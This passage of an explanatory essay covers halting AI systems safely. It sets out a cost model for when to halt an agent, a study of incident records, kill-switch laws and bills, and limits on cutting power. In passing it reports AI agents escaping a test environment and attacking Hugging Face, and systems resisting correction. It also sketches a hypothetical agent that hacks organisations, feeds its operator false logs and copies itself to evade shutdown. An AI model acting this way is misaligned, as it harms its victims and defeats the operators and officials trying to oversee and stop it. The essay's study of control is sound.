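A high C also requires much better monitoring. Suppose one agent run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor raises the alarm in 90 percent of dangerous runs and 1 percent of harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance that the run is dangerous is about 0.9 percent, which justifies a halt when C = 1 but not when C = 100. To reach the 10 percent needed when C = 100, the monitor's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08 percent. Until then, an operator who follows the rule will not halt the agent after any alarm, even a correct one.

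Staged fallback helps because it gives the operator more than two options. If p = 5 percent and H = 1,000, letting the agent run carries an expected harm of 50. If a full halt causes a harm of 100, the operator following the simple rule leaves the agent running. But if removing some of the agent's permissions causes a harm of 5 and prevents four-fifths of the agent's expected harm, the total is 5 + 10 = 15, less than either alternative. This result depends on the four-fifths estimate, which would be hard to trust if the agent were looking for ways around its restrictions.

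C also depends on how long the halt lasts. The grid's batteries may keep C close to zero for the first ten minutes, while the third day of manual operation, with tired staff and rotating power cuts, may add more to C than the first two days combined. An operator who expects to need several days to investigate should use the value of C for a halt of that length.

### Whether halting will become unaffordable

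Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, these institutions have less reason to serve people, and competition pushes each company or country to replace people before its rivals do.

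This process raises C in the halting rule. Each year after the grid company adopts its agent, more dispatchers retire, the printed schedules get further out of date, and customers add equipment that only the agent can coordinate. Nobody decides to make the agent impossible to halt, but if C reaches 200 while H stays at 1,000, the company will follow the rule and keep running an agent that it believes has a 19 percent chance of causing a disaster.

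But C depends on choices that companies and governments can still make. They can keep contracts with competing providers, practice running without the agent and pay for manual capacity that they hope not to use. If these measures reduce C from 100 to 10, the suspicion needed for a halt falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. The Boeing 777 shows that an industry can keep an older, simpler controller ready for decades when safety depends on it.

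Each measure has a weakness. Competing providers keep C low when one model has to stop, as in June 2026, but not when all advanced models share the danger and have to stop together. Drills reveal missing staff and outdated instructions only if managers take the agent away for long enough, and the programmers METR studied show how strongly people may resist that. Reserved manual capacity protects against the widest range of failures, including the loss of all AI, but it is the most expensive measure and the easiest to cut after several years without a failure.

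The reply is therefore convincing about what is technically possible, but less so about what companies will do voluntarily. A grid company that pays 20 dispatchers to stand by has higher costs than one that doesn't, while much of the benefit goes to customers who would otherwise lose power. Some proposals would legally require companies to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, which would impose that cost on all of them.

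## What incident records and laws say about stopping AI

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalog of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often anyone stops an AI system that is doing harm. In May 2026 the database held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez set aside 80 to develop the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classify the other 1,400 independently.

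Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80 percent. Withdrawing a system after the harm was over did not count as stopping it. For example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley mall ran into a small child in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots off duty within days, but the study records no stop.

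| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

The automatic cutoff, which comes closest to what people usually mean by a kill switch, was the rarest. In the other 209 cases, some institution had to learn of the harm, decide to act and have the power to do so, none of which a nuclear weapon's weak link requires.

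### What was missing

The models also classified whether a stop would have been possible, and the final coding included no cases where it was impossible. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an existing way to stop the AI but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either the legal authority to require it (506 incidents) or the technology (126) was missing.

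For years, American courts made bail and sentencing decisions using COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, despite its documented inaccuracy and racial skew. The law left a gap because no institution had the job of suspending the program. Such gaps varied greatly across cases, depending on the type of harm and the system's autonomy.

| Type of incident | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
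|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 92% | 8% |
| Societal harm | 90% | 10% |
| Informational harm | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 20% | 80% |
| System with no agency | 87% | 13% |
| System that assists a human decision | 58% | 42% |
| Agentic system | 14% | 86% |

The last row covers only 35 incidents. Perez counts driverless cars and patrolling robots as agentic, and only six of the row's 30 technical gaps involved software agents. The row is therefore weak evidence about agents that handle bills or dispatch power.

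Systems with more autonomy were stopped more often. Those with no agency were stopped 18 percent of the time, those that assist a human decision 23 percent, and agentic ones 32 percent. The pattern holds after Perez controls for the type of harm. This may be because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous, but the data don't show which.

Only two incidents in the data involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the Grok chatbot kept returning to a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. The data end before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026.

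The two models' answers matched in about 80 percent of incidents on what stopped the system, but in only about 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled the disagreements by reviewing cases personally and by applying rules fixed in advance. Those rules mostly favored the answer less helpful to the study's argument. Settling the contested cases the other way would raise the share of incidents without a stop to about 86 percent. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases where the models' answers matched and changed the answer in five, so two models can make the same mistake.

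It is less certain that law is missing more often than technology, because the finding depends on one coding rule. Under that rule, harm from deepfakes and similar content on platforms counts as a legal gap. Both models cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those cases had counted as technical gaps, the legal share would have fallen from 80 percent to about 41 percent.

The study uses a database of public reports, and a malfunction is less likely to make the news if someone stops the system before it does harm. People may therefore stop malfunctioning systems more often than the study suggests. The database is also more likely to include visible harms, such as deepfakes, than failures inside a company.

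Perez measured whether systems stopped, not whether stopping was safe, and this is the main limit for the question of safe states. A halt that left users without water counts as a stop, just like one that left them unharmed. The judgment that a stop was always feasible also does not show how much damage stopping would have done.

### Seven binding rules in forty documents

Perez next examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to be able to:

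- the EU AI Act
- California's AI Transparency Act
- two sets of Chinese measures, on generative AI and on human-like chatbots
- two Korean framework acts
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence

Most of these laws do not require anyone to stop a running system. California's labeling act, for instance, applies when a customer alters a licensed system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The developer must then revoke that customer's license within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

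Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law cover systems that are already running. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government with no organization to support it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can require them to.

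The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit the companies to delay or withhold development or release in some circumstances, but don't require them to be able to halt a model already in use. None of the forty documents specifies the order in which to halt an agent's model, tools and servers. The Chinese chatbot measures come closest to specifying what must be preserved after a halt, because they require a provider that stops its service over a major security threat to store the relevant records.

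### A halt "in a safe state"

The EU AI Act is the only one of the forty to name the condition a system should stop in. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to let the people overseeing it interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans elsewhere, but only as optional ways to make a system robust.

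The Act's high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The provider of an agent that balances a power grid could meet the requirement by designing a handover to the grid company's operators, but the provider can't make the company employ enough of them. Under a narrower reading, the provider could comply by leaving the software in an orderly condition, whatever happened to the grid.

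Another clause requires the deployer, the organization using the system, to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The clause makes no exception for cases where suspension is itself dangerous. Public authorities can order a system's withdrawal or recall, but they cannot press the stop button or order a running system into a safe state.

The Article 14 duty to supply a stop button also may not apply yet, depending on whether a proposed delay took effect. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

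### Proposals in the United States and Britain

California's legislature passed a more explicit bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a full shutdown, and to take into account that doing so "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The closest federal counterpart is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 House bill.

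| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must be able to stop | Training, the model and all versions of it under their control | The model's output, users' access, particular accounts or patterns of use, and the whole system |
| Who can order a halt | No public authority | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after a serious incident |
| Who weighs disruption to infrastructure | The developer | The Secretary, when writing the rules |
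| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In a House committee in late November 2026 |

The House bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Incidents that could lead to an order include a loss of control and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users as far as practical and confirm that it had carried out the order.

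When writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider whether companies should be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The rules do not have to require this. An emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not repeat the instruction to consider infrastructure for these orders. The Secretary could therefore follow the bill and still shut down a model that a water company needs.

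The bill may also not cover some of the cases that prompted it. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began during a test of an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Fable 5 might also have fallen outside the bill in June 2026, because the model had no revenue the year before.

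Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill 5417 among recent kill-switch proposals. In September, Republican John Kennedy sought unanimous consent to advance the AI Emergency Button Act, but the Senate blocked the attempt, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection defeats such a request, so the result is weak evidence of how the Senate would vote. Perez reports that, as of October, Congress had enacted no law on stopping AI.

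On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order intended to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. An executive order doesn't need a legislative vote, but it generally directs state agencies and can't by itself impose the duties on companies that SB 1047 would have created.

The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch that same month, as Hale (2026) reported in *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'*. The quotation continues "created in the US", so the objection is that a British switch would not stop American systems. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, which he said Britain would pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20. He indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law. The government thus supports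 human control but has not committed to a domestic power to halt AI systems.

### Why cutting the power may not work

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that US officials could not quickly cut off the electricity to an AI system within the law. The paper treats a power cut as a last resort because it is the costliest and least precise option. It would come after revoking the agent's credentials, shutting down the model or the building, and cutting network connections.

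In the main scenario, a mid-sized company licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. Nobody at the company notices because the agent gives it false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted version. If the company won't act, officials would probably have to go to court, which takes time.

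Disconnecting the building from the grid might not stop the agent either. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Data center engineers work to prevent the shutdown that officials would be trying to cause. Their backup generators keep computers running through an accident, unlike a nuclear weapon's weak link, which makes the weapon fail in one.

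Officials would also need to know which building to disconnect. Running a model takes much less computing than training it, so an agent could be running at any of many small sites. If it can copy itself elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall interviews Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who calls a local cutoff "technically trivial" but a global one "an almost impossible thing to do".

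Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a power cut can range from one chip to a whole data center. The choice affects how soon officials can justify acting. Suppose an agent could do 1,000 units of harm, disconnecting it alone would do 1 unit, and disconnecting the whole data center would do 300. Under the halting rule from the previous section, a 0.1 percent chance that the agent will do that harm justifies disconnecting it alone, while disconnecting the data center requires a 30 percent chance.

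The narrow halt, however, requires officials to identify which customer is running the agent, and the false logs in the Brown scenario would make that harder.

### Laws that would provide for a safe state

Most of these bills are about who can order a halt. Perez also proposes duties that would make the aftermath safer. The first would require providers of physical equipment operated by an agent to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use to start a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge.

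A stop control suits a kitchen robot, but it can't recall a payment. On a power grid, it would have to halt the agent and start a simple controller in its place. It also works only if someone uses it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. People may well also hesitate to stop a machine whose purpose they don't understand.

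A guaranteed minimum service most directly addresses the lack of a safe state. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep essential services going by law when their AI is interrupted, at a level set for each sector. A hospital might have to be able to triage patients, a bank to authorize payments and a water company to maintain supplies. Existing US continuity rules for health care, electricity and banking require emergency and recovery plans, but according to Perez none requires an organization to be able to provide its service without AI.

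This approach defines safety by the service people still receive, not by the condition of the software, so it could apply to an agent whose work can't stop. As with the grid company's last fallback stage, the rule would have to state how long the service must last, and regulators would have to test it.

Institutions would also have to keep offline copies of essential records and practice restoring them. Individuals would have the right to keep copies of their important medical and financial records in a repository the agent cannot access. Perez would also delay when some actions become final, as the software queues described earlier do.

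Finally, an order to halt an agent would have to state the conditions for restarting it and who may certify that they are met. The conditions should cover both the original fault and unfinished work, such as the billing agent's double payments.

### Harm and misuse

A broad kill switch could do more damage than the system it stops. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that depend on a model the government shuts down. In a more extreme case, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that cutting power or digital networks to contain an AI could disable life-support equipment and break supply chains.

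An official might also use a kill switch to punish a company, or an attacker might trigger it by impersonating an official. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

The AI Kill Switch Act lets companies challenge a shutdown order, but the process is slow. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department then has five days to respond. If it doesn't respond, the request fails. The order stays in force while the request is pending. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last a week before the request is decided or fails. A business that uses the model to draft advertisements could probably wait that long, but a utility might not be able to.

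In response, Gruetzemacher proposes making shutdowns less harmful in advance. For accidents, such as several AI systems driving one another out of control, the paper recommends circuit breakers that operators can reset quickly, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. It also recommends strengthening food and medicine supplies and adding spare power capacity. Officials are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know that people can get through it. These measures reduce the cost C in the halting rule.

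A quick reset is less useful against an AI that is deliberately working against people, because the AI may have left hidden copies of itself. Gruetzemacher therefore says responders have to remove the threat before lifting the restrictions, which could keep services down for much longer.

The reply addresses the worry about harm better than the worry about misuse, because making shutdowns less disruptive also makes it easier to order one without good reason. Perez's proposals deal with misuse separately. Systems would verify that an order is genuine, and each order would identify the activity to stop, give reasons, expire soon unless renewed and be open to prompt review. These checks need not delay an urgent halt if the review comes afterward, as it does in the House bill. But halting before the review relies on hospitals and utilities coping in the meantime, which the duty to provide a minimum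 service is meant to ensure.
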